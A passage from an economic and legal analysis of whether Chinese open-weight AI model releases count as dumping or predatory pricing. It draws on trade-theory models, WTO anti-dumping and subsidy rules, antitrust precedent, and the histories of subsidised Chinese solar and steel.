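In the first example, suppose one developer releases its weights instead of selling access. The 40 is now the cost of inference, which remains even when the weights are free. Hosts in any country can run the model, and competition among them pushes the price down to 40. If the closed model is no better than the free one, its developer has to match that price. Buyers then use 60 units, and neither developer makes a profit.

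| | Exporting country's net gain | Rival's profit, less any subsidy | Buyers' surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No subsidies | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| One country pays 15 per unit | 450 | 225 | 1,012.5 |
| Both countries pay 12 per unit | 288 | 288 | 1,152 |
| One developer releases its weights | 0 | 0 | 1,800 |

Releasing the weights eliminates both the rival's profit and the exporter's, and the exporter still has to pay for training. The subsidy was originally meant to capture export profits, and none remain. Buyers gain so much that if more than 40 percent of them lived in the rival's country, that country would be better off overall.

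Hurting the rival doesn't justify releasing the weights either, at least in this example. A subsidy of 30 per unit would cut the rival's profit from 400 to 100 and leave the exporting country with 400, the same as before. Giving the model away would take the rival's remaining 100 but cost the exporting country its 400. A government would choose that only if it cared far more about weakening the foreign lab than about its own income, which Burns's version of the dumping claim requires.

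A release could cost much less than this for two reasons. First, the exporting country may earn income from other products, such as cloud services. If each of the 60 units of use brought in about 6.67 this way, the country would recover the 400 it gave up, and 7.5 would match its return under the best subsidy. Second, the developer may not have been able to earn the 400 anyway. A lab gives up little by letting others run its model if it lacks the chips to serve foreign customers, or if those customers will not send their data to China. Moonshot was turning away subscribers shortly after it launched Kimi K3, so its lost sales were probably well below what the example assumes. I think the biggest weakness in applying the theory mechanically is that it assumes a free release is costly, when it may have cost some Chinese labs little.

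The example also exaggerates the harm to the closed lab by assuming identical products. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that users keep paying several times as much for closed models as for open ones. Closed developers can also compete by offering what a downloaded file does not include, such as a company that takes responsibility when something goes wrong.

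A government that subsidises steel exports pays again for each tonne. If it pays to train a model, it pays once, and the model can then spread to any number of users at no further cost to the treasury. This makes the support more like a research subsidy. *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (Spencer and Brander, 1983) analyses research subsidies with much the same logic as export subsidies: the country gains because its firm competes for profits in a market with few sellers. Cheap copying makes wide adoption affordable for the government, but it doesn't produce the profits on which that gain depends.

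Releasing a model's weights is also a stronger commitment than a subsidy, because a government can cancel a subsidy but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A release is therefore more likely than any ministry's promise to convince foreign investors that a certain level of AI will stay cheap.

Finally, rivals can build on the product. A company that downloads Kimi can retrain it and sell the result, as Anysphere did with Composer 2, and a competing lab can study how the model works. Buying Chinese steel doesn't give a foreign steel maker the means to produce it. Some of the benefit of a Chinese training subsidy therefore goes to foreign developers, including those it is supposed to harm.

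*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how this leakage affects a developer's ability to keep its customers. In the paper's economic model, a company builds an application on one developer's AI model, and a rival AI model arrives in the second period. The company gains skills that apply only to the first model by using it, which encourages it to stay. But the more open the first model is, the easier it is for the company to adapt the rival's. The company stays only if kQ ≥ η, where Q is how much it used and adapted the first model, k is how much that experience helps, and η is how open the first model was.

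If k is large enough, the developer charges a low fee at first to build up the customer's experience, then collects more fees from the same customer later. This resembles the dependence described in the dumping claim. However, the developer must then keep its model only partly open, because full openness would make it too easy for customers to leave. Xu and colleagues restrict k to a range where this is true, so the conclusion partly reflects an assumption. Under this analysis, a critic alleging dumping would have to show that experience with a Chinese open-weight model is so specific to that model that it outweighs everything its openness gives to competitors.

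Under the same model, Beijing's payments to API users might not benefit them. Xu and colleagues find that a small subsidy per unit of use can lead a developer to abandon its low-fee strategy. In their illustrative example, a subsidy of 0.5 might lead the developer to raise its fee from 0.8 to 2.5, so users would pay 2.0 after the subsidy. The developer also makes its AI model less open. This happens only for some values of k, and at others users gain.

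### When a firm would release its model without state help

Low export prices don't require a government strategy. Some of the research that Krugman (1986) surveys in *Industrial Organization and International Trade* treats dumping as ordinary price discrimination, in which a firm charges less in countries where customers are more sensitive to price. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, asks when a profit-seeking company would charge nothing for its AI model.

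Habibi imagines a technology company that owns a share of all the software applications that could use a language model. It has a model of its own, and a free model of lower or equal quality already exists. The company can keep its model closed and license it to other software makers, who will pay only for the amount by which it beats the free one. Or it can release the weights, give up the licence income, and let outsiders help improve the model. The choice affects how quickly the model gets better:

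- If the model stays closed, next period's quality is q + ψK, where q is today's quality, K is the computing power the company itself puts into using and improving the model, and ψ is how much that work helps.
- If the company releases it, next period's quality is q + ψK + φL, where L is the computing power outsiders put in and φ is how much their work helps.

Better quality raises profits in all the company's own applications. The company therefore weighs the future value of the extra φL against the licence fees it would lose, taking into account that it can delay a release but cannot undo one.

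A company with a small lead over the free model has little licence income to lose, so it releases its model openly. Above a certain lead, it keeps the model closed. Openness is most attractive to companies that own a moderate share of applications. A company with few applications gains little from a better model and prefers to sell licences, while one that owns most applications makes most improvements itself and hardly needs outsiders. If outsiders contribute very little, no company releases its model.

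In the model, closed developers also set their licence prices below the level that would bring in the most money today, because customers who leave for the free AI model help to improve it. A closed American lab might therefore keep its prices low purely to defend itself, without intending to drive anyone out.

Habibi tests part of the theory on 86 released models. For every 10 points by which a model beat the best open one on MMLU, a 100-point test of general knowledge, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release it openly. Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 points more likely to release a model openly than other for-profit developers. Habibi also compared the activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with that of 4,800 programmers outside AI. After Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, the researchers' activity rose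 by an estimated 40 to 140 percent. ChatGPT had started a rush into the field a few months earlier, so LLaMA may not have caused all of that increase. The figures still support the idea that a release attracts outside work.

Alibaba fits this theory well. It has many applications and a large cloud business, and its closed models would have had to compete with good free ones. The theory also matches Yang Zhilin's remark about leaders and laggards. DeepSeek and Moonshot fit less well, because they own few applications of their own. For them, having little to lose by releasing a model with no clear lead probably matters more than gaining from outside improvements.

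Reputation could then decide whether a developer opens a model. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) includes reputation as a benefit that a developer earns from openness instead of licence fees. In its analysis, developers tend to keep strong models closed and open weaker ones at least partly, especially when the reputational reward is high. Liang Wenfeng described the same trade-off when he said that open source earned DeepSeek respect.

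Habibi, like Qiu and colleagues, explains why companies that are behind release their models without assuming that a government is involved. Habibi also predicts that a developer will start holding models back once it has a large enough lead over the free alternatives. Qiu and colleagues, whose analysis includes no free rival, predict that a developer will tend to hold its model back once the model is good enough to earn substantial licence income without outside improvements. A state that wanted its best models to stay open would then have to order their release or compensate the developer for the lost licence income.

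## Whether a free model can count as dumping or predatory pricing

Releasing a model's weights for free doesn't fit the legal definition of dumping or predatory pricing well. Dumping is normally judged by comparing an export price with a home price, and Chinese developers charge nothing for weights at home or abroad. In predatory pricing cases, courts consider whether the seller could profitably raise prices later, which is hard when others already have copies of the weights. Paid access to the same models, sold from China by the token, is closer to dumping because there is a price to compare, but international dumping rules cover goods and probably don't apply to it.

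### The trade-law test

The *Agreement on Implementation of Article VI*, usually called the Anti-Dumping Agreement, sets the test for dumping that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must apply. Before imposing an anti-dumping duty, a country must show that the product's export price is below its "normal value", that a domestic industry making a similar product has suffered material injury, and that the dumped imports caused the injury. Normal value is ordinarily the price in the exporter's home market. If a factory sells a pump for $100 at home and $80 abroad, the dumping margin is $20, or 25 percent of the export price. The importing country doesn't need to prove that the factory intended to drive competitors out of business.

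If the home price is missing or unreliable, investigators can use the price in a third country, or construct a normal value from the cost of production, overheads and a reasonable profit. They can also disregard home sales below full cost if those sales continue for long enough, normally a year, in substantial quantities and at prices that will not recover all costs within a reasonable time. If the pump costs $110 to make and sell, and a normal profit is $10, its normal value becomes $120 and the margin doubles to $40.

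USTR, the office that runs US trade policy, argues that prices and costs in a non-market economy are unsuitable for dumping comparisons, so US investigators usually value a Chinese factory's labour and materials at another country's prices. Mitchell's *Navigating State Interventions* describes WTO cases about biodiesel, fertiliser and copy paper in which importing countries used anti-dumping duties to offset a raw material that a foreign government had made artificially cheap. WTO panels ruled against the importing country each time. An investigator who raised Moonshot's recorded electricity costs because Gansu discounts power would be making a similar adjustment.

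### Downloaded weights

Investigators ordinarily measure dumping by comparing a product's export price with its price in the home market. Open weights are free in both, so there is no dumping margin. An investigator might argue that a giveaway is not an ordinary sale and construct a normal value from production costs. The result would depend almost entirely on how the investigator allocated the cost of training, because an extra copy costs next to nothing. Kotasthane and colleagues cite an estimate of about $200 million for training a frontier open-weight model in 2026, which is $200 a copy if spread over a million downloads. But that average means very little, because one copy may go to a student who rarely uses it and another to a host that serves thousands of companies.

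The Anti-Dumping Agreement requires investigators to consider how a company has allocated its costs in the past, though a young lab may have no established practice. Investigators must also adjust for one-off costs that benefit future production. Training is such a cost, because labs use much of what they learn from one model to build the next.

The lack of an export price is also a problem. Investigators can work backwards from the first resale to an independent buyer, which for Kimi might be an American host's sale of tokens. But they would have to subtract the host's profit and its costs, including chips and electricity in the United States, and little or nothing would remain for the weights.

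Injury depends on which American companies make a "like product", meaning one that is identical or closely similar. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to closed models. American companies that release weights, such as Google and Nvidia, also give them away, so Chinese models cannot undercut them on price. These companies could instead claim "material retardation", a form of injury in which imports prevent a domestic industry from becoming established. The House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative with the price and performance that the market wants. That finding would help such a claim, but the claimants would still have to show that cheap Chinese models caused the gap, and Meta's retreat from open weights may also have contributed.

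Even a successful dumping case might raise no revenue. A duty set as a percentage of a free file's price would be zero. A fixed charge per download would be hard to collect, because once one copy is on an American server, later downloads don't have to cross a border.

### Paid access sold from China

Paid access has both a home price and an export price, so investigators can compare them. But prices are low in China too. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) describes a deepening price war there, in which companies offer discounts to gain market share. If Moonshot charges Chinese customers no more than foreign ones, there is no dumping margin unless investigators reject the home price as below cost.

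Whether a price covers a model's full cost depends on how many tokens the developer sells, which it doesn't know when it sets the price. Suppose a developer charges an average of $3 per million tokens and spends $1.50 of that on inference. The other $1.50 goes towards $200 million of training, so the developer must sell about 133 trillion tokens to break even. At a trillion tokens a day, that takes a little over four months. At 200 billion a day, it takes nearly two years, and customers will probably have moved to a newer model by then. The same price would be above full cost in the first case and probably below it in the second.

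Some evidence fits the legal idea of injury. Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, reported that OpenAI would cut prices for two models by 80 and 20 percent, and that Anthropic had abandoned a planned price rise. The Anti-Dumping Agreement treats both lower prices and prevented price rises as possible effects of dumping. But it requires investigators to separate the effects of dumping from those of other known causes, such as developments in technology. The falling cost of inference and the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic would probably both count as other causes.

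### How anti-subsidy duties differ

An anti-dumping duty responds to a company's price, while an anti-subsidy (or countervailing) duty offsets money or other help from a government. One product can be subject to both. In August 2026 the US Commerce Department found dumping rates of 130.86 percent and subsidy rates of 134.75 percent for Chinese producers of van-type trailers, according to MLex (2026).

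Under the WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures*, a subsidy is a financial contribution by a government or "public body" that gives the recipient a benefit. Other countries can act against it only if it is specific to certain companies, industries or regions, and they must generally show harm. The agreement bans outright any subsidy that is conditional on exporting, but a subsidy is not banned merely because its recipient exports.

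Some Chinese support for AI would probably meet this definition. Vouchers for training models, for example, give government money to a fairly narrow group of companies. State-owned China Mobile's purchase of DeepSeek shares might not count, even if it overpaid. Mitchell explains that the WTO's appeal judges decided majority state ownership does not make a company a public body unless the company also possesses or exercises governmental authority. Government purchases of API access might not count either, because the agreement lists purchases of goods but not services.

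Grossman and Sykes (2025), in *International Discipline of Government Subsidies*, describe two remedies. A country worried about imports into its own market will usually prefer a countervailing duty. A country whose exporters are losing customers elsewhere has to complain to the WTO, which would suit the case of American labs losing business in Indonesia or Brazil. But the WTO's appeal body has had no members since late 2020, so a government that loses a case can appeal and leave it unresolved. Grossman and Sykes also ask how anyone can measure a subsidy accurately in an economy with as much state influence as China's. The cheap bank capital that Kotasthane and colleagues describe would be especially hard to convert into a duty rate.

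### Goods, services and the lapsed ban on download duties

Governments wrote both agreements for goods. Software on a disk is a good, but WTO members have never settled whether it is still a good when downloaded. In a related area of American law, a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the US International Trade Commission could not block digital files for making dental aligners, sent from Pakistan to Texas, because its power over imported "articles" covered only material things. Paid access to a hosted model looks even less like a good, since the model stays on the developer's computers and the customer receives only answers.

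If model access is a service, WTO rules do not provide for anti-dumping duties on it and contain very little on subsidies. In the services agreement (GATS), members recognise that subsidies can distort trade in services and commit to negotiating rules on them, including on whether countervailing measures are appropriate (Honeck, 2006, *Subsidies in the GATS*). Negotiations began in 1995, but members have not yet agreed on any rules.

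A separate promise not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions lapsed on 30 March 2026, when a ministerial conference in Cameroon failed to extend it. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) calls this the first expiry since 1998, but CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, says the promise also lapsed after the failed Seattle conference of 1999. Members had disagreed about what the promise covered. According to the World Trade Institute (2026), some interpretations include the digital content, while others cover only its transmission.

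The lapse removed one obstacle to an ordinary tariff on downloads, but it did not turn downloads into goods or give free ones a price to tax. According to IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (July 2026), immediate duties are unlikely because they would be hard to apply. Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial* reports that some members have also negotiated a separate agreement that bans such duties.

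### The antitrust test

Antitrust law is more tolerant of low prices than anti-dumping law, because its main purpose is to protect buyers. In 1975 the legal scholars Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner proposed that courts treat a price as predatory only when it is below marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. Since marginal cost is hard to measure, they suggested average variable cost as a substitute. In *Brooke Group* (1993), a case about a price war over cheap cigarettes, the US Supreme Court required proof that the price was below an appropriate measure of cost and that the seller had a real prospect of recouping its losses. The Court did not decide which measure of cost to use.

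Free weights easily pass Areeda and Turner's test, because another copy costs almost nothing. Paid access passes if the price covers the cost of inference. Independent hosts provide a rough check on this. MERICS, a German research institute on China, notes that the profits from open-weight models used abroad often go to these hosts rather than to the Chinese developers. If an American host can make money at a price close to Moonshot's, Moonshot's price probably covers its inference costs too, assuming the two run the model about equally efficiently.

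A US appeals court applied the same reasoning to free software in 2006. Daniel Wallace wanted to sell an operating system and sued IBM, Red Hat and Novell for helping to make Linux available at a price nobody could beat. Judge Easterbrook (2006), in *Wallace, Daniel v. Int'l Business*, described predatory pricing as a sequence of low prices, the exit of rivals and then monopoly prices. Monopoly prices could never follow in this case because the Linux licence requires improved versions to stay free. The court upheld the dismissal of Wallace's claim.

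The argument fits AI models less well. Many Chinese licences allow others to sell modified versions without sharing them, and the original developer can keep its next model closed. But it can't withdraw the old one, which limits what it can charge. If a customer values the free model's work at $10 and the new closed model's at $13, the developer can charge at most $3 more than the cost of using the free one. It can charge more as the old model becomes outdated, so it could recover some of its losses if rivals stopped releasing good models.

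Stopping those releases would require many competing developers to act together. In 1986 the Supreme Court found it implausible that Japanese television makers had conspired for two decades to drive out American producers with low prices, partly because the companies would have borne years of losses without ever gaining a monopoly. Beijing could coordinate Chinese developers better than the television makers could coordinate themselves, but nobody has shown that it has such a plan for prices.

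European Union law would be somewhat easier for a complainant to use. EU courts do not require proof of recoupment, and they can condemn prices above average variable cost but below average total cost if the seller intended to eliminate a competitor. But the seller must already dominate its market, and no Chinese developer dominates the European market for AI models.

### Whether the word fits anyway

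Critics can accept all this and still argue that the economic harm is the same. Francis (2026), who runs an AI company serving the police, grants that it is debatable whether open-weight releases are dumping "in a trade sense", but thinks they could devastate American labs either way. A major lab can spend more than half of its computing budget on research and training, a cost that a company avoids if it downloads and hosts a free model.

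In *Flooding the AI Frontier*, the essayist bturtel compares Chinese models to subsidised Chinese manufacturing. American engineers might specialise in adapting Chinese models and lose the skills to build their own, much as the country lost toolmaking skills when factories moved abroad. bturtel concedes that switching models can take a single change in the code, which weakens the comparison. But trade law gives some support to calling this dumping, because it protects producers and does not require that the exporter be able to raise prices later.

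A definition based on a low price and harm to rivals would also cover Linux, Meta's Llama and every other free program that competes with a paid one. Easterbrook noted that people still buy good software when a free but imperfect substitute exists, citing Microsoft Office, which outsold its open-source competitor. Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, reject the dumping charge because they believe a shortage of chips led private companies to turn to open release.

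Critics could narrow the definition to free products with government funding. That would exclude Llama and most of Linux, but it would still include publicly funded research software that anyone may use. Grossman and Sykes warn against rules that discourage government activities with benefits for other countries, and they cite knowledge creation as a standard reason to subsidise. A publicly supported model that foreigners can study and reuse has some of those benefits, even if it also hurts OpenAI. "Subsidised competition" describes the complaint more accurately than "dumping", and it leaves open whether the subsidies are large enough to explain the low prices.

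## What subsidised Chinese solar panels did to rivals and buyers

Solar panels are an earlier case of subsidised Chinese competition, with two decades of data. Chinese cities began supporting panel makers in 2007, hundreds of firms entered the market, and prices collapsed. Buyers benefited greatly, many Western makers failed, and most of the world came to depend on Chinese factories. But Chinese makers have never kept prices high for long, and most of the large ones were losing money in 2026.

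### From city subsidies to cheap panels

To make an ordinary solar panel, factories refine silicon into polysilicon, slice it into wafers, turn the wafers into cells that generate electricity, and assemble the cells. China's solar industry first grew by exporting, mainly to European countries that paid their citizens to install solar power.

*The Incidence of the U.S.-China Solar Trade War* (Houde and Wang, 2024) lists the main kinds of help that Chinese panel makers received: tax breaks, free or discounted land, cash grants and cheap loans. The state-controlled China Development Bank became their main lender. City officials had a personal reason to be generous because their promotion depended partly on local growth. Each city wanted its own solar company, and nobody was responsible for the total across cities.

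Chinese solar panel production grew by 76 percent a year between 2004 and 2013. Panels cost roughly $5 per watt in 2004 (in 2024 dollars) and 91 percent less by 2019, so the price of panels for a 5-kilowatt home system fell from about $25,000 to about $2,250. The world's installed solar capacity grew 173-fold over the same period.

Prices might have fallen without the subsidies, as they had for decades before China entered the industry. In *Ray of Hope?*, Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the subsidies' effect. They searched a database of Chinese laws and found that 43 of China's 358 cities had introduced a total of 78 solar subsidies by 2020. They matched these to records of 1,718 solar manufacturers.

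The researchers grouped subsidised cities by the year their subsidies started and compared each group with cities that never subsidised solar. They weighted the never-subsidised cities to match the group's trend before the subsidies, then measured how far the two diverged afterwards. Comparing subsidised cities with all the others would be misleading without this step, because a city might subsidise solar because its solar industry was already growing.

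The results depend on what the city paid for:

| Yearly outcome per city | Average city | Effect of installation subsidies | Effect of production subsidies | Effect of production and innovation subsidies together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patents by solar firms | 13 | None detected | +20 | +26 (weak) |
| Number of solar firms | 2.9 | None detected | +2.5 (weak) | None detected |
| Revenue, million yuan | 157 | None detected | +329 | +397 |
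| Panel capacity, MWh | 82 | None detected | +367 | +481 |
| Solar exports, $ million | 19 | None detected | +27 | +32 (weak) |

"Weak" marks results that are significant only at the 10 percent level. Subsidies for installing panels did little for local factories, because residents could buy panels made in another city. Every city that subsidised innovation also subsidised production, so the comparison cannot show the effect of innovation subsidies alone.

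Banares-Sanchez and colleagues also report that a subsidy of any kind raised patents by about 64 percent, measured on a logarithm-like scale. When they count patents directly, the average effect is about six a year and could be due to chance, so the results for production subsidies are more reliable than the 64 percent figure. Patents weighted by later citations also rose, which suggests that firms were not just filing worthless ones. Revenue per unit of capital, a rough measure of productivity, rose most in cities that subsidised both production and innovation. However, the researchers count cities without solar production as zero, so some of that increase may come from new factories opening rather than existing ones improving.

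To estimate the national effect, they built a model in which cities can take business from one another but also learn from each other's inventions. In the model, prices fall by half between 2006 and 2020 with the subsidies and by a quarter without them, so they conclude that subsidies explain about half of the price fall. But actual prices fell much further than the model's did, so the subsidies' share of the real decline is less certain.

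Banares-Sanchez and colleagues also estimate that China gained $1.65 for every dollar of subsidy, or about twice that including the benefit of lower carbon emissions. The $1.65 figure is generous because it counts manufacturers' extra revenue as a benefit. Most of that revenue pays for Chinese labour and materials, but some of those workers and materials would otherwise have produced something else. The data also end in 2020, before the industry's worst losses. In July 2026 the researchers listed the effect on the rest of the world as a question they had yet to study.

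### The companies that failed

Solyndra, a Californian company, made solar panels without silicon. That was attractive in 2008, when a shortage pushed polysilicon above $400 a kilogram. In 2009 the US government guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra. Polysilicon and the panels made from it then became much cheaper, and the company filed for bankruptcy in September 2011.

Germany's Q-Cells, the world's largest solar cell maker in 2008, filed for insolvency in April 2012. Hanwha, a South Korean group, bought it later that year and still uses the name. SolarWorld, the German company whose complaint led to the American duties, filed for insolvency in May 2017.

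The price collapse also ruined Chinese firms. In March 2013 Suntech, a Wuxi company that had recently been the world's largest panel maker, defaulted on $541 million of bonds, and its main Chinese subsidiary entered bankruptcy. Suntech's failure fits a race between cities to build factories better than a plan to destroy foreign rivals, because such a race could easily bankrupt firms in both China and the West.

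Chinese subsidies were one of several causes of the Western failures. European governments cut their payments for solar installations after the financial crisis, just as new factories were opening. Some makers had also signed long-term contracts to buy polysilicon at the high prices of the shortage. Still, if production subsidies raised Chinese output as much as the city comparison suggests, they must have taken sales from competitors abroad.

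*Industrial Policy and Trade Tensions in Strategic Sectors*, an International Monetary Fund paper by Rotunno, Ruta and Verma (2026), finds the same pattern across advanced industries. In its simulations, China's subsidies between 2015 and 2023 raise its exports in these industries by about 12 percent in the long run. With all countries' subsidies included, European and American electronics exports fall by up to 7 percent. The paper also finds that the subsidies lower global welfare because they cost more than they add to wages. Solar may be an exception, since the simulations leave out the benefit of clean energy in reducing climate damage.

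### Who paid for the duties

In October 2012 the US Commerce Department set anti-dumping duties of 18 to 250 percent on Chinese solar cells, plus anti-subsidy duties of about 15 percent. Chinese makers could avoid them by using cells from Taiwan, so in 2014 the department extended the duties to cover that route. In 2018 President Trump added a 30 percent tariff on cells and panels from nearly all major exporters, and then another 25 percent on Chinese ones.

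The European Union chose a minimum price instead. From August 2013, Chinese makers could sell a limited quantity in Europe without paying duties if they charged at least €0.56 per watt, a figure the EU later adjusted. Makers that refused faced duties averaging 47.7 percent. Under a minimum price, the foreign seller keeps the extra money that a duty would give to the importing government. The arrangement lasted until September 2018, and SolarWorld failed while it was in force.

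*Strategic Avoidance and the Welfare Impacts of U.S. Solar Panel Tariffs* (Gerarden, Bollinger and colleagues, 2026) tracks where Chinese companies made their panels. The share they made outside China rose from 5 percent in 2012 to 20 percent in 2019, mostly in Southeast Asia. Companies exposed to the American duties moved more production than others. The paper estimates that making a panel in China cost about two-thirds as much as making it in the United States, with other countries in between. So the duties mainly moved production from the cheapest country to somewhat more expensive ones, without bringing much to America.

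Houde and Wang estimated who gained and lost from the duties on Chinese makers, using home solar installations from 2012 to 2018. Their sample covers about a fifth of American home solar capacity:

| Group | Effect of the duties, $ million |
| --- | --- |
| US households buying solar systems | −413 |
| US installers | −342 |
| Chinese panel makers | −356 |
| US panel makers | +9 |
| US government revenue | +508 |

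Households and installers together lost $755 million, while American panel makers and the government gained $516 million. Households lost about $48 for every dollar that American makers gained, although the government could have returned the duty revenue to them. These estimates assume that Chinese companies paid the full duties. If avoidance halved the effective rates, the gains and losses would also fall by about half.

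In this study, a dollar of duty raised the price of an installed system by $1.16, but Gerarden and colleagues find that wholesale panel prices rose by less than the duty. Both findings can be true because many local markets have few installers, who can add their own margin to a higher panel price.

The duties probably also reduced employment in the American solar industry. Gerarden and colleagues calculate that the duties created some factory jobs but eliminated more installation jobs, because fewer people bought panels. A modest subsidy for American factories would have increased both kinds of job. Neither study estimates the value of having a domestic supply in a crisis, which is the main remaining argument for the duties.

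### Whether manufacturing came back

In Gerarden and colleagues' model, American factories supplied less than a quarter of the country's panels even after the 2018 tariffs. The largest American maker, First Solar, survived with thin-film panels, which the tariffs did not cover.

American panel assembly grew quickly only after August 2022, when Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which pays manufacturers a tax credit for each watt they produce. At the time, American factories could assemble fewer than 10 gigawatts of panels a year. By early 2025 they could assemble more than 50, but cell production remained very small, so most of these factories still needed imported cells.

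Capacity also overstates how much the factories make. Coalition for Prosperous America's *US Solar Supply Chain 2025* (2025) found that most American panel factories were running well below capacity and that companhad suspended or cancelled many of their projects. The coalition campaigns for tariffs, so it has a reason to stress the industry's weakness. Its example is Meyer Burger, a Swiss company that opened a panel factory in Arizona in July 2024 and cancelled a cell factory in Colorado a month later, blaming low prices. The company's American and German subsidiaries filed for insolvency in 2025.

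The United States meanwhile targeted Chinese makers' production in Southeast Asia. In April 2025 the Commerce Department announced duties on cells and panels from Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, which reached 3,521 percent for some Cambodian companies that had stopped cooperating with the investigation. Factories were already opening in Indonesia and Laos, and in July American makers asked for duties on imports from those countries and India. FTI Consulting's *Solar Shock* estimates that if tariffs made imported panels 15 percent more expensive, developers might drop about 14 gigawatts of large solar projects over five years, compared with the 41.4 gigawatts they installed in 2024.

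India has had more success. In April 2022 it imposed a 40 percent duty on panels and 25 percent on cells, alongside subsidies for factories and a list of approved makers. By August 2025 the approved factories could assemble 100 gigawatts of panels a year, though India still imported most of its wafers. *Mixing Tariffs and Subsidies for Industrial Policy Objectives in Oligopolistic Markets* (Garg and Saxena, 2025) finds that if India wants a given increase in domestic output, a small tariff with a subsidy is always better than a subsidy alone. The paper takes the goal of producing more at home as given, while Gerarden and colleagues ask whether tariffs left the United States better off, so its finding does not contradict the American studies.

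### Whether Chinese makers ever raised prices

After Solyndra, Q-Cells and others were gone, panel prices kept falling for most of the decade. If the low prices had been predatory, they should have risen.

The main exception came in 2021 and 2022, when demand for panels grew faster than the supply of polysilicon. The Chinese price of polysilicon rose from under 100 yuan a kilogram to about 300, and panel prices rose by roughly a quarter, to about 2 yuan per watt. Tongwei, the largest polysilicon maker, made a profit of 25.7 billion yuan in 2022.

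Chinese policy may have made this shortage worse. In 2014 China placed heavy duties on American polysilicon in retaliation for the panel duties, and in 2019 REC Silicon closed its plant in Washington State after losing access to Chinese customers. More foreign capacity would have moderated the price rise. But the surviving polysilicon makers in Germany and South Korea could also charge more, and Chinese panel makers were among the buyers who paid the higher prices. The polysilicon makers' gain was temporary and came from scarcity at one stage of production, about ten years after the first Western panel makers failed.

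High profits attracted new factories, again with local government help. *资金博弈光伏周期底部，三季度主产业链亏损逾300亿* (魏, 2026) reports that capacity had expanded rapidly since 2020 while growth in demand slowed, and that from the end of 2023 prices fell at one stage of the supply chain after another. By late 2024 panels sold for about 0.7 yuan per watt. LONGi, one of the largest makers, has lost money in each of the twelve quarters since the end of 2023.

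In the first nine months of 2026, 19 of 22 listed Chinese makers of polysilicon, wafers, cells and panels lost money, and the group lost a net 31.4 billion yuan (about $4.6 billion). Tongwei alone lost 6.8 billion yuan. Companies that sell inverters and other equipment did much better, and across all 99 listed solar companies that Wei counted, profits almost cancelled out the losses. Some Chinese firms therefore earn good money from solar power, but they are mostly not the ones that undercut Western panel makers.

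Chinese panel makers could not keep prices high because they were competing with one another. Brander and Spencer's argument for export subsidies relies on a few firms earning high profits, but new Chinese entrants kept competing those profits away. Much of the benefit of the subsidies went to foreign buyers instead.

China's government now wants solar prices to rise. In July 2025 the country's leaders promised to curb "disorderly" price cutting, as part of a wider campaign against what officials call involution, or competition so intense that nobody profits. The price of polysilicon rose from about 35 yuan a kilogram to around 50 by September. That December, leading polysilicon producers set up a joint company to help buy out and close surplus capacity. But in January 2026 China's competition regulator warned the producers not to agree on prices or output. The government ended its tax rebate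 on solar exports from April 2026, which raised the cost of selling abroad.

The next step is national standards for energy use and efficiency, which are due to take effect in January 2027 and should force out older factories. 陆 (2026) reported in *光伏六巨头前三季度亏损250亿元* that prices at the main stages of production recovered somewhat in August 2026. Most of the largest makers lost less in the third quarter than in the second, but the wafer maker TCL Zhonghuan said that prices were still close to cash cost, the amount a factory must spend to keep running. Polysilicon plants were expected to run at about 35 percent of capacity in October. At the end of that month, the industry held 587,000 tonnes of unsold polysilicon, more than six months of demand. Demand in China had also weakened, with new solar installations down 54 percent on the first nine months of 2025.

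If the campaign succeeds, foreign buyers will pay more, and critics could reasonably call that late recoupment. Showing this would require prices that stay well above full cost for years without attracting new factories. A price rise that only ends makers' losses would not be enough, and most makers were still losing money in November 2026.

### Dependence on one country

Buyers have come to depend on China for solar panels without paying monopoly prices. The International Energy Agency estimated that in 2021 China had 79 percent of the world's manufacturing capacity for polysilicon, 97 percent for wafers, 85 percent for cells and 75 percent for panels. The share for panels was lower partly because Chinese companies had built factories in Southeast Asia, so it understates how much of the industry they control.

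The figure for wafers matters most. A country can assemble panels fairly quickly, as the United States and India have shown, but its factories still need cells, and cell makers need wafers. In December 2022 China's commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of the technology for making large wafers. Buyers could still buy panels under such a restriction, but it would be harder to build an alternative supply.

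Dependence on Chinese solar panels has already caused buyers problems other than price. In 2020 about 45 percent of the world's polysilicon came from Xinjiang, where researchers and several governments have reported forced labour among Uyghurs. When the United States banned goods from the region in June 2022, customs officers held up large numbers of panels because importers struggled to prove where the silicon came from.

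Losing access to Chinese panels would still be less dangerous than losing a fuel supply. An installed panel works for 25 years or more without its maker's help, much as a downloaded model does, so a cut-off would delay new projects rather than cause blackouts. The United States experienced a mild version of this in early 2022, when the Commerce Department began investigating panels from Southeast Asia. Importers feared retroactive duties, deliveries slowed, and developers postponed projects until President Biden suspended any new duties for two years. The US government caused this disruption, but it was serious because buyers had so few other suppliers.

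## What steel and shipbuilding show about overcapacity

A surplus can reach foreign markets even when a country has stopped adding factories. China's steelmaking capacity fell slightly between 2021 and 2025, but its steel exports doubled because Chinese builders needed less steel. Research on shipbuilding estimates that China itself gained very little profit from its subsidies. Both cases are a better guide to inference, which needs chips and electricity, than to model weights, which don't have to be manufactured.

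### How surplus steel becomes cheap exports

Suppose a mill spends $450 a tonne on ore, coal, energy and labour, and another $100 a tonne repaying the loans used to build it. If the price of steel falls to $500, the mill loses $50 on every tonne it makes. It keeps producing because it would still have to repay the loans if it stopped, and would then lose $100 for every tonne it didn't make. Blast furnaces make stopping even harder, since they have to run continuously between major repairs and need decades of use to recover their cost.

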